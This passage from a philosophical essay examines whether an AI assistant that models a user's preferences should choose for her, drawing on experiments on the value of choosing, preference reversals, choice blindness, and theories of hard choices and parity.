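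In another version, a coin toss replaced the other person. The average premium fell by half, which suggests people were paying partly to stop somebody else from deciding for them. The other half is harder to explain in Scanlon's terms. When a person likes two lotteries equally, picking one shows almost nothing about her taste, and losing the pick to a coin is hardly an insult. Perhaps some people simply like to choose. Scanlon's account allows for this, since he doesn't claim his list is complete.

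### Is the premium a mistake?

A sceptic could reply that these people are confused. They may have what psychologists call an illusion of control, the mistaken belief that one's own involvement improves one's chances. Or they may be acting out of habit. In everyday life, strangers who choose for you often choose badly, so people learn to make their own decisions, and they may keep doing so in a laboratory where they gain nothing by it. On this view, Ana's assistant should give her wish to choose no more weight than a superstition.

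Owens and colleagues have a good answer to the first objection. If a participant overestimates her chances, she gives a higher estimate for her own question, and the researchers attribute the resulting bets to overconfidence. They count as a preference for control only the bets on herself that her stated beliefs don't explain.

The preference for depending on oneself may be even larger than reported, because of how participants were paid for their estimates. In some cases, the computer compared a participant's estimate of her chance of answering a question correctly with a randomly drawn probability. If her estimate was higher, she earned $20 for a correct answer. If it was lower, she got a lottery that paid $20 with the drawn probability. Someone who cares only about money should state her true belief. But a participant who believes her chance is 60% and would rather depend on herself than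 on a lottery can say 70%, which keeps the bet on herself even if the computer draws 65%.

*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* tested this kind of method and found that people overstated their beliefs about themselves by 18% because they wanted control. At least 68% of what would normally look like overconfidence was deliberate overstatement. If the quiz participants did the same, some of the overconfidence that Owens and colleagues subtracted was a preference for control.

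Owens and colleagues have weaker evidence against another explanation, that people dislike betting on odds they know little about. Participants know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so the researchers gave some of them more information about their partners, including a score on an earlier quiz. The average price of control did not fall. In the pooled choices, however, the gap between what people did and what their estimates justified shrank to 0.4 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partners against their own estimates. They may be right, but this group had only 26 people, too few to settle the matter.

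Freundt and colleagues reduce the role of overconfidence by having participants choose between lotteries they value about equally. Their measure of indifference is imperfect, but among the most consistent half of participants, picking the better lottery could add less than 1% of the total, while the premium for choosing was 5.6%. Indifference alone doesn't rule out a superstition that a lottery is luckier if you pick it yourself, but a superstitious person should pay as much to avoid a coin's pick as a stranger's, and participants paid only half as much to avoid the coin's. The premium also wasn't related to questionnaire answers about how much control people feel they have over their lives, as it might have been if it came from a general sense of being in control.

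Habit is harder to rule out. In the quiz, people mostly bet on themselves against their own estimates when the two estimates were close. When the estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, they almost always took the better bet. This shows that they weighed control against money, but it doesn't rule out habit, because people also drop habits that become expensive. None of these experiments shows that the participants would still want to pay for control if they thought carefully about why they wanted it.

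However, a defender of the replacement argument can't easily press this objection. The argument's first premise is that outcomes should match a person's preferences, and it doesn't exclude preferences that began as habits. Ana's taste for mushrooms may also be a habit. A defender who counts only well-informed preferences can dismiss a wish to choose that rests on a false belief about the odds, but a habit need not involve any false belief. Scanlon's wish to choose the anniversary present doesn't rest on one, because he already grants that his wife would choose better.

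The experiments are less useful for estimating how large the bonus should be. Freundt and colleagues warn that preferences for choosing may depend heavily on context, and people have almost nothing to express when they choose between the lotteries in their experiments. We can therefore infer little from a 5% premium there about what Ana would give up to decide where she works.

### When the delegate is a machine

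People who seem to distrust algorithms may mostly want to keep the decision themselves, according to *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025). The paper reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could delegate to an AI system or to another person. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, also finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

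People's preference for delegating to an AI rather than a person fits the coin-toss result, since in both cases they minded giving up the choice less when no other person took it over. This favors Ana's assistant over a human delegate, though people still want to choose for themselves.

Another experiment, with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, tested something close to a preference model. Participants chose between lotteries and could let an algorithm choose for them, according to *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from TWI, an economics institute in Switzerland. Most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the expected payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to one designed to predict their choice from their earlier choices while avoiding obviously bad options. Participants were also more likely to abandon this preference-based algorithm after a lottery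 paid nothing, an effect not found with the payoff-maximising one.

This finding counts against the expectation that people will welcome a delegate because it decides as they would. The researchers rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' picks as a main reason for the difference. One possible explanation is that the maximising algorithm provides a skill that many people lack, while the other only reproduces their own judgement. Participants may also have doubted that a few past choices showed what they wanted, and a model with years of data might overcome that doubt.

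### Choices people are glad to lose

More than a quarter of the participants in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues paid not to choose, so an assistant that always returned decisions to its user would serve some people badly. Scanlon expects people to differ in how much they value choosing. For example, some drivers think they lose something important if the law makes them wear a seat belt. Scanlon thinks the loss is trivial and prefers that the law require it.

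He therefore distinguishes the value a choice has for a particular person, given what she cares about and how well she would choose, from the rough standard values used in moral argument. People rely on the standard values because they rarely know the individual ones. Ana's assistant might know how much Ana values particular choices, including that she would be relieved never to compare insurance policies again.

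A preference model is not always the right delegate for someone who wants to avoid a choice. Scanlon imagines that a friend and a stranger are competing for a job. He would prefer the result not to depend on him, and he wants it to be clear that the outcome need not reflect his view of their merits or how he weighs merit against loyalty. If he hands the decision to a perfect model of his preferences, the outcome still reflects those judgments. A disappointed friend could reasonably conclude that Scanlon would have picked the stranger. To avoid that, he needs a delegate whose decision doesn't depend on his preferences, such as a colleague who has never met either candidate.

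## Preferences that take shape in the choosing

The second premise of the replacement argument is that a person's preferences are settled before the choice. Psychologists mainly check this by asking for the same preference in different forms to see whether the answers agree, or by measuring it before and after a choice to see whether it changes.

### Two bets, two answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average of $3.94. The students first picked the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a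 time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one if they owned it.

The 173 participants picked the safer bet in a pair about half the time, but they usually put a higher price on the riskier one, even when they had just turned it down. Of the participants, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had picked the safer one. The opposite inconsistency, picking the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare, and 144 participants never showed it.

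Suppose a student picks the safer of two bets, then prices it at $3.80 and the riskier one at $5. If he prices them honestly, he is indifferent between the safer bet and $3.80, and between the riskier bet and $5. He would rather have $5 than $3.80, so by transitivity he prefers the riskier bet. But he picked the safer one, so no single ranking fits both his choice and his prices.

Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that if random slips were the only cause, the two kinds of inconsistency should have been equally common, but 42.5% of the answers were inconsistent in one direction and 3.1% in the other. They also had 14 men play for money and answer everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and 11 of them still reversed at least once.

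The experimenters then tried to persuade these eleven to change their answers. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had picked the safer bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. At his final prices, he would buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one and sell that for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points. Six of the eleven changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how trades like these would lose them points. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt.

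Lichtenstein and Slovic think people work out the two answers differently. Someone setting a price starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little when the odds are poor. Someone comparing two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning has more influence on the choice. One participant said this gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

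Ana's assistant could face the same difficulty with the job offers. If asked which job she would rather have, Ana might think about her home town and pick the hospital. If asked how much money it would take for her to give up each offer, she might start from the salaries and name a larger sum for the job in the capital. The assistant could record both answers accurately and still not know which job she prefers.

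### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing may also change people's preferences, which in this research usually means how much they report liking something. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment in which people rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate the set again. Typically, they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists have explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. Someone who has turned down an attractive item can reduce the discomfort by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought.

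If this is right, Ana's later happiness with the hospital job would be poor evidence that she preferred it beforehand, because choosing the other job might have made her just as fond of that one.

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's result would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. The problem is easiest to see in a related experiment they criticise, which Egan, Santos and Bloom ran with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The experimenters found three items that a child seemed to like equally, let her choose between two of them, and then let her choose between the rejected item and the third one. Children took the rejected item 37% of the time. The experimenters expected 50% if preferences had not changed, so they concluded that rejecting an item had made it less attractive.

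But suppose the child had slight, fixed preferences all along. Call the items apple, banana and cherry. There are six possible orders of preference, and a child who takes the apple over the banana has ruled out three of them. The remaining orders are apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana, and the cherry ranks above the banana in two of these. So we should expect children to take the banana about a third of the time, even if choosing has no effect on them.

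The same thing happens in Brehm's design, though it is harder to spot. Suppose 100 people rank one picture 7th and another 9th. Their preferences are fixed, but the rankings measure them imperfectly. When they rank the pictures again, the average gap is still two places. If 75 of them choose the 7th-ranked picture and 25 choose the 9th, those who chose the 7th probably liked it more all along, so in their second ranking it might be three places ahead on average. For the others, it might be one place behind. The overall average is still two, since 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.

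The researchers, however, measure movement towards whichever picture each person chose. For the 75, the chosen picture's lead grows from two places to three, a gain of one. For the 25, the chosen picture goes from two places behind to one ahead, a gain of three. The average gain is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 places, although nobody's liking for either picture has changed. The gain arises only because the choice sorted people by preferences they already had.

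Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that it is mathematically incorrect, though the result holds in a particular case. The experiments are more persuasive. Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. In the second group, the print that people would later choose had already gained 1.75 places on the other. The gain in the first group was 2.20, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In another study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The gains were 1.94 places for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not, a difference that just missed statistical significance. These results are consistent with a real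 effect of choosing, but a smaller one than psychologists had thought.

Later research supports a modest effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies whose designs avoid the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no evidence that unpublished null results explained it.

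One way to avoid the problem is to make people choose blind, so that their choices can't reveal what they already like. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan did this in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), where people rated holiday destinations before and after a choice they believed they were making subliminally. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, a later paper on arbitrary choices, ratings of the chosen options rose only when people believed that they, rather than a computer, had made the choice. So if the assistant accepts the hospital job, Ana may like it slightly less than if she had accepted it herself, however well the assistant predicts which job is right for her.

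Some choices seem not to change preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) ran a large experiment with lotteries that paid real money. Some participants first chose each of eight target lotteries over an obviously worse one, while others rejected each target for an obviously better one. Everyone then chose between the targets and new lotteries. The first group chose the target 6.05 times out of eight on average, and the second 6.02. But an obvious choice gives people nothing to feel uneasy about, and the paper leaves open whether choices with real trade-offs change preferences.

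*Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* reports that ratings change most after difficult choices, so the effect would be more likely when Ana chooses a job than when she chooses dinner. However, the statistical problem is also worse for difficult choices, because an easy choice that everyone makes the same way gives no information about how people differ.

It is also unclear why choosing changes liking. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* repeated another classic experiment, in which people write an essay against their own views. Those who had more choice about writing it did not change their attitudes significantly more than those who had less. This counts against dissonance as an explanation, but it doesn't undermine the corrected studies of choice, which measured the change in liking directly.

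### Switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

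Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and at most 26% when switches they reported noticing afterwards are included. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features found only in the photograph they were holding, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others cited features found only in the photograph they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Independent raters judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

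An assistant that learns from what Ana tells it may therefore be misled, because her reasons for a past choice may be partly invented, even when she is sincere. The assistant also cannot safely treat her acceptance of an outcome as proof that it guessed correctly. If it orders the wrong dish and tells her it is her usual, she may explain why she likes that dish.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) report a later experiment in which 40 participants chose between the same pairs of faces a second time, without any switches. When the experimenter had originally handed them the photograph they chose, participants chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a switch, they repeated their original choice only 56.6% of the time. When they had not noticed the switch, the figure was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had first rejected more often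 than not.

The last figure may overstate the effect, because people with weak preferences may be more likely both to miss a switch and to change their minds. But the 56.6% includes every switch, noticed or not, and the experimenter decided which pairs to switch. The comparison with 93.3% therefore doesn't have the problem that Chen and Risen found in Brehm's design.

Participants may only have wanted to be consistent with what they thought they had chosen. *The right face at the wrong place* lists this among several explanations, along with memory and dissonance. But at the end of the 2013 experiment, participants rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. They gave the faces they had first rejected an average of 5.2 after a switch and 4.6 otherwise. This suggests that the false feedback changed how much they liked the faces, though they may also have remembered their supposed choices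 when rating them.

People have little at stake when they choose between photographs of strangers, and they may know much better what they want from a job. But Johansson and colleagues cite related work that found choice blindness for jam and tea in a supermarket, and for moral judgments on current political issues. They also report that choice blindness could strongly influence voting intentions a week before a national election. If Ana's assistant tells her that she has always favoured a certain candidate for mayor, hearing this may help make her favour that candidate, which is one way a model can shape the preferences it predicts.

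### The inner rational agent

Many economists respond to findings like these by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, and use those preferences to judge what is good for them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it implicitly divides a person into an inner rational agent with coherent preferences and a surrounding psychological shell that distorts those preferences.

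The replacement argument works only if people have something like this inner agent. If Ana had one, her conflicting answers about the jobs would be distorted reports of a settled ranking, and a good enough model might recover the ranking from them. But Infante and colleagues see no psychological basis for assuming such a ranking exists.

Purification works well enough when the mistake is a false belief. Ana would not have ordered the pasta if she had known about the walnuts, and the assistant can correct for this. The students with the bets are a harder case, because they had all the odds and payoffs. If they had reasoned well, they would have seen that their answers conflicted, but not which one to give up. A student could restore consistency by choosing the riskier bet or by lowering its price.

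*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to defend purification without assuming an inner agent. "Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks. The paper distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can look for a coherent version of Ana's preferences without claiming that some hidden part of her already has coherent preferences.

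This may be a good defence of purification, but it doesn't support the second premise. A coherent ranking that an economist constructs from Ana's conflicting answers isn't one she had settled on before choosing. If several coherent rankings fit her answers about equally well, somebody still has to pick one.

Sugden would rather not construct a ranking. In his 2004 article *The Opportunity Criterion*, he proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well the results satisfy their preferences. One set of opportunities is better than another if it contains everything in the other and something more, even if the person's choices from it would be inconsistent. So an economist does not need to know which bet a student truly prefers. The student should be free to play either bet, or to sell it if someone will pay the student's price.

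Unlike the rule that counts options, this criterion compares two menus only when one contains the other, so it can't rank lamb and soup against risotto alone. It also leaves out what the dieter gains by paying extra to avoid seeing cake. But by this criterion Ana clearly loses something when the assistant turns down the post in the capital without asking her, even if she would have refused it herself.

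That won't trouble someone who only wants her preferences satisfied. But Sugden's criterion shows that economists can evaluate choices without assuming people have coherent preferences.

### Which context counts?

The best defence of the second premise is that many preferences are stable. Most of these experiments use options that people find hard to choose between, such as bets of equal value or pictures from the middle of a ranking. Even so, when Chen and Risen's participants ranked the prints twice before making the critical choice, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. People who received the photograph they had chosen nearly always chose the same face again. Sugden chose coffee over Coke for years. Nothing in this research suggests that Ana would prefer soup to risotto if someone worded the question differently.

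Unstable preferences may also be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce reversals, and the reversals occurred. In another experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, they found that the difference between the possible losses was a strong predictor of which bet people picked, with a correlation of 0.82, but not of the prices they set. The ratio of the possible winnings correlated at 0.55 with how many people priced the riskier bet higher, but hardly at all with which bet they picked. Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out that economists can recover underlying preferences from variable choices if stable mechanisms govern the variation.

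A model that learned these mechanisms could predict that Ana will pick the hospital job if she compares the offers directly, but that she will put a higher price on the post in the capital if she considers each offer separately. No single ranking of the jobs fits both predictions, but the model doesn't have to use one.

The second premise is that there is a fact about which job Ana prefers. However, the model now predicts a different answer for each way of asking her, and if it acts without asking, it has to select one of those answers.

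The choice Ana would have made without the assistant may not express what she wants, even though it is the natural one to predict. Suppose she would have read both job offers after a double shift and accepted whichever was at the top of her inbox. The assistant can predict this and accept that job for her, but then the order of her emails has determined where she works. Satisfying preferences seems important because they express what a person wants, and this choice hardly does.

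The modeller could instead ask what Ana would choose after a good night's sleep, with both offers side by side. That is probably better for her, but it relies on a view about what makes a decision good, which the modeller can't get just from data about what she does in each situation. Economists face the same problem. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that approaches in the field differ mainly in the assumption they use to infer the preferences that count from people's behaviour. Some assume that these preferences do not depend on context, while others rely on consumer sovereignty.

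A cautious defender could let the assistant act only when Ana would choose the same thing in every plausible context. It could then order the risotto, because she would choose it tired or rested, from a long menu or a short one. This rule seems sensible, and it limits the assistant to preferences that are settled in the sense the premise requires. The assistant would leave Ana to choose between the jobs and to decide how to make that choice. She might compare the offers side by side, put a price on each, or talk them over with her mother. Working out which of these methods to trust may be a large part of the decision, and even then she may find that she ranks neither job above the other.

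## Hard choices: when the preferences do not settle the matter

Suppose Ana compares the two jobs in every sensible way and each time prefers neither. Even an assistant with complete information about her preferences couldn't determine from them which job to accept.

An economist may say that Ana is indifferent, meaning that she ranks the jobs equally and can toss a coin. But her preferences may instead be incomplete, meaning that she neither ranks one job above the other nor ranks them equally. A utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, because it requires completeness. Unlike Sen's choosers, who had to act before they had finished judging their options, Ana may have finished and still have no ranking.

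### An extra thousand dollars

A small pay rise can tell indifference from incompleteness. Suppose the employer in the capital offers Ana another $1,000 a year, and she responds as follows:

1. She prefers neither the hospital job nor the original post in the capital.
2. She prefers the post in the capital with the extra $1,000 to the same post without it.
3. She does not prefer the better-paid post to the hospital job.

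If Ana had ranked the original jobs equal, then preferring something to one would have meant preferring it to the other, so she would have chosen the capital for the extra $1,000. She didn't, so she did not rank them equal. No utility function fits all three of her answers. The first requires the original jobs to have the same utility, say 10. The second requires the better-paid job to have a utility above 10, but the third requires it to be no higher than 10.

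Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz trace current research on such cases to Joseph Raz, who in 1986 treated this pattern of answers as the "mark of incommensurability".

Ana may know enough about the jobs and still find neither better. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang describes someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. She isn't missing any fact, because she is the authority on how things taste to her. Chang suggests that the same may hold for careers, but this is less certain because people can't experience both careers before choosing.

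The argument allows for money to matter, since a large enough pay rise would persuade Ana. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how a model could represent preferences like hers, following an idea of Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. The model would weigh her goals in several acceptable ways and assign her a preference only if they all gave the same ranking. Suppose the hospital job scores 9 for closeness to home and 4 for pay, the post in the capital scores 3 and 8, and each extra $1,000 adds 0.1 to the score for pay. Ana would accept giving closeness to home anything from 35% to 45% of the weight.

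| Job | Home 35%, pay 65% | Home 45%, pay 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Capital | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Capital, $1,000 more | 6.32 | 5.81 |
| Capital, $10,000 more | 6.90 | 6.30 |

The better-paid post in the capital ranks above the original one under both weightings. If it pays only $1,000 more than the original, it ranks above the hospital job under one weighting and below it under the other. If it pays $10,000 more, it ranks above the hospital job under both.

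So a profile can contain a gap in Ana's preferences if its designers allow for one. Wang argues that current AI agents don't allow for such gaps. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, combines safety, comfort and progress into one weighted score, and a single score always ranks one option above the other or makes them equal. Ana's past choices would not reveal the gap either. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona makes the same booking whether he preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and came to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over.

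### Parity and commitment

Chang's theory concerns which option is better for a person, whatever that person prefers. Most theorists assume that if two options are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse or equally good. Chang adds a fourth relation, parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. A sorbet and a pie might be on a par because they are about equally delicious overall, but in very different ways. Options on a par differ in value, unlike equally good options, but the difference favours neither.

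Raz thought that options like these cannot be compared. Chang objects that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, and she doesn't see how they could if the options were incomparable.

Her explanation is that people can add to their reasons. Most reasons are what she calls given, meaning that they hold whatever the person decides. The hospital is near Ana's mother, for example, and the capital pays better. When the given reasons are on a par, Ana can commit herself to some feature of one option. If she commits to living near her mother, she creates a new reason to take the hospital job, which may now be the job she has most reason to take. Someone else with the same offers could commit to a career in the capital and be equally right. Unlike a promise, a commitment needs nobody else to accept it, and Ana can withdraw it a moment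 later. Her given reasons still limit what she can justify by committing.

Instead of committing to an option, a person may drift into one because it is easy or will please her parents, and Chang counts this as rational too. "Law schools are populated with drifters," she writes. But in an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she says drifting would be a shame.

The power to create reasons is the most contested part of this theory. If Ana can make a reason by an act of will and cancel it a moment later, it is unclear how the reason could guide her. Chang points to commitments, such as those to a spouse or a cause, which seem to change what people have reason to do. A sceptic can explain much of this by other facts, such as what the spouse has come to expect. But people often experience such commitments as their own doing before anyone else relies on them, which Chang's view captures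 and the sceptic's explanation leaves out.

### Vague or merely unknown

Broome, in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, offers a simpler account. Sometimes neither of two colours seems redder, yet they don't seem equally red. Broome thinks that "redder" is vague in such cases, and that "better" is vague in the same way. On this reading, each weighting in the table is one way to make "better job" precise. The capital is better on some weightings and the hospital on others, so it is indeterminate which is better, and $1,000 is too little to change that. Ana should therefore say only that the better-paid post isn't clearly better than the hospital job, rather than deny that it is better.

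Broome offers two arguments for this view and calls neither conclusive. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases without relying on a disputed principle that Broome used. Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, also defends the account but admits that it remains unpopular.

A few philosophers think that one weighting is correct and that we just don't know which. If home should count for exactly 41%, the hospital job scores 6.05 and the post in the capital scores 5.95, or 6.01 with the extra $1,000, so the hospital job is slightly better either way. This view explains the small-improvement argument without giving up completeness, but it implies that there is an oddly exact fact about how much a home town is worth to Ana.

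Chang objects that if hard choices were cases of vagueness, stipulating an answer would leave nothing of substance to discuss. If we stipulate how few hairs make a man bald, we can stop arguing about whether a borderline man is bald. But if Ana stipulates that home counts for 40%, she can still sensibly wonder which job to take. Chang calls this leftover question "resolutional remainder". This is a good point about jobs, but few people would keep wondering about the sorbet, so a defender of vagueness could say that Ana keeps wondering because so much depends on the answer.

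The dispute affects what an assistant may do. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, says that a machine may toss a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or vaguely ranked, but that parity alone never permits this. Wang, however, sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang's position also fits poorly with her tolerance of drifting. If Ana can rationally take a job because it is the easiest one to accept, it is hard to see why she can't take it because a coin came up heads.

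### The son and the prospective parent

The standard example of a hard choice comes from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the German occupation of France, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother, who had already lost a son in the war. Wang adds that even if the student could foresee exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much his mother would suffer, he could still find neither option better. Making his staying slightly easier on his mother, or his service slightly more useful, would not settle the choice.

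A profile of this student could record that he loved his mother and wanted to avenge his brother, and could include every forecast he lacked, but it might still not show whether his love was stronger than his wish to fight. The student hoped his feelings would decide for him, so that he would stay if he loved his mother enough. Sartre answered that the student could know his love was strong enough to keep him at home only after he had stayed. That may exaggerate, since years of small sacrifices are some evidence of love, but in those years he had never had to choose between his mother and the war.

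Sartre told the student that he was free and had to invent an answer. Chang reads Sartre as holding that no reasons or values exist before the choice. She thinks the student had plenty of reasons and that they were on a par. Andersson and Herlitz note that, whichever theory is right, a choice that existing standards leave open gives a person room to create an identity. On both Sartre's view and Chang's, therefore, a profile of the student's preferences would lack the identity he creates by choosing.

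The profile may give a clear answer at first and still be a doubtful guide to the choices that L. A. Paul calls transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Having a first child can be both. In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes her as saying that such a decision can be rational, but not if the person makes it by imagining what having her child would be like and assigning values to what she imagines.

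One objection is that people know more than this suggests. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences resemble old ones, and that partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable an experience would be. A preference model could help with that estimate, because it might have records of thousands of people who resembled Ana before they had children.

The second difficulty remains even with better forecasts. Suppose Ana now prefers to remain childless, and the model correctly predicts that she will be glad of that choice if she makes it, but will come to prefer being a parent if she has a child. A profile taken today contains her present preference and may include forecasts of both later ones, but the assistant can't learn from it which of them should count. Ana may reasonably go by her present preference, but she is then deciding not to count the preference she would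 have as a parent. Her case goes well beyond the modest shifts in liking that psychologists have measured after ordinary choices, because she would judge the decision by different standards in each of the two possible futures.

Some transformations do not come from a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love changes people gradually. A first coffee or dinner together transforms nobody, but after decades the couple have preferences and projects that neither could have imagined. An assistant that managed Ana's diary by her current preferences might correctly turn down each dinner that looked dull. It would still greatly influence which wishes she came to have, even though it never overrode a settled one.

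### Which ideal Ana?

If Ana's actual preferences do not settle the matter, a defender of the replacement argument can ask what she would prefer under better conditions. The model could simulate an Ana who is fully informed, has thought calmly for years and has made no reasoning errors. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines the theory behind this proposal, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. It holds that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this view and says it was roughly his best guess about the nature of value.

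One of his worries is that the idealisation may not give a single answer. The simulated Ana has to reflect in some order and in some surroundings. Suppose one version spends her first year of reflection in her home town and takes the hospital job, while another spends it in the capital and stays. Both are calm and know all the facts. If each also understands how the other reached her view but still keeps her own, more information won't make them agree.

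The modeller could run a thousand versions of Ana and go with the majority, but someone would have to choose which thousand to run and how to count them. A still more ideal Ana could make that choice, but someone would then have to choose among versions of her. If the modeller instead picks the version that seems wisest, where Ana works depends on the modeller's view of wisdom.

Carlsmith concludes that a person can choose how much authority to give to different processes and imagined advisers, but that these do not supply a standard, independent of her, that settles what she should value. Ana may decide to trust the version of herself who spent a year at home. That is a good way to use a simulation, but deciding to trust it is also a choice. Carlsmith adds that people cannot spend their lives approximating the self they would become, and must actively help create it.

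His objection is weaker when nearly all reasonable idealisations agree, as they surely do about the walnuts in Ana's pasta. Its strength also depends on how much they would disagree about larger matters, which nobody has measured.

### Predicting which way she will jump

The strongest reply to all this is that the assistant can predict Ana's choice without finding a settled preference. She will accept one of the jobs by Friday even if she ranks neither above the other. People who are torn still have habitual ways of deciding, and the assistant might become 95% sure from her earlier dilemmas that she will go home. If neither job is better, accepting either is no mistake, so the assistant may as well accept the one it predicts she would choose. She will then probably get the job she would have taken anyway.

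This reply drops the second premise as stated, since the assistant is no longer matching a preference Ana already has. It is still a serious defence of the conclusion, and someone who cares only about the outcome for Ana will find nothing missing from it.

On Chang's view, however, a correct prediction cannot replace Ana's own commitment. Suppose the assistant predicts correctly that Ana would commit herself to living near her mother and take the hospital job. Her commitment would have given her a new reason, and the hospital job would have become the one she had most reason to take. But the assistant accepts the job on Tuesday, before she has committed to anything, and predicting her commitment does not create that reason. Her given reasons are still on a par. She has a job that is no worse than the other, when she could have had one that was right for her partly because she had committed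 to it.

This loss occurs only in some cases. If Ana would have drifted into the hospital job, acting on a correct forecast doesn't prevent any commitment she would have made. If she committed years ago to living near her mother, she already has that reason, and the assistant can include it in her profile. But the profile may be out of date, because she can withdraw the commitment without telling anyone.

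Ana could also commit after the assistant has chosen, though the commitment still has to come from her. Nothing in Chang's account seems to rule out her committing, on her first morning at the hospital, to the life the assistant picked. She would then have the missing reason, but it would be a reason to stay in a job she already has. She might equally find that she wants to commit to the life in the capital, and by then someone else may have the job there.

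People who reject will-based reasons can still accept part of the argument. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation, and takes no position on where reasons come from. On that definition, Ana would have come to prefer the hospital job by deliberating. If the assistant acts first, she may get the job without having formed that preference. A defender of the assistant can answer that satisfying the preference she would have formed is good enough. That view is coherent, but its defender must explain why a preference she never had should matter so much. Carlsmith's problem also returns if different ways of deliberating would have led her to different preferences.

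If Broome is right that the comparison is vague, a forecast of Ana's choice is an acceptable way to settle it, and perhaps better than a coin because it reflects something about her. Her remaining complaint would be that she wanted to decide for herself. If instead one job is better but nobody can tell which, the forecast is good evidence only if Ana tends to choose the better option. There is little reason to expect that she does in the small-improvement case, because she can't tell which job is better.

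### Returning the choice

Chang wants designers to build AI systems that recognise hard choices and leave them to people. According to The Dartmouth's report of her talk on the proposal, *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), the user of such a system can either commit or drift. Her decision overrides the system either way, but only a commitment influences how the system handles similar cases later. This addresses the problem of the Lisbon booking, because the user tells the system whether she has committed or drifted.

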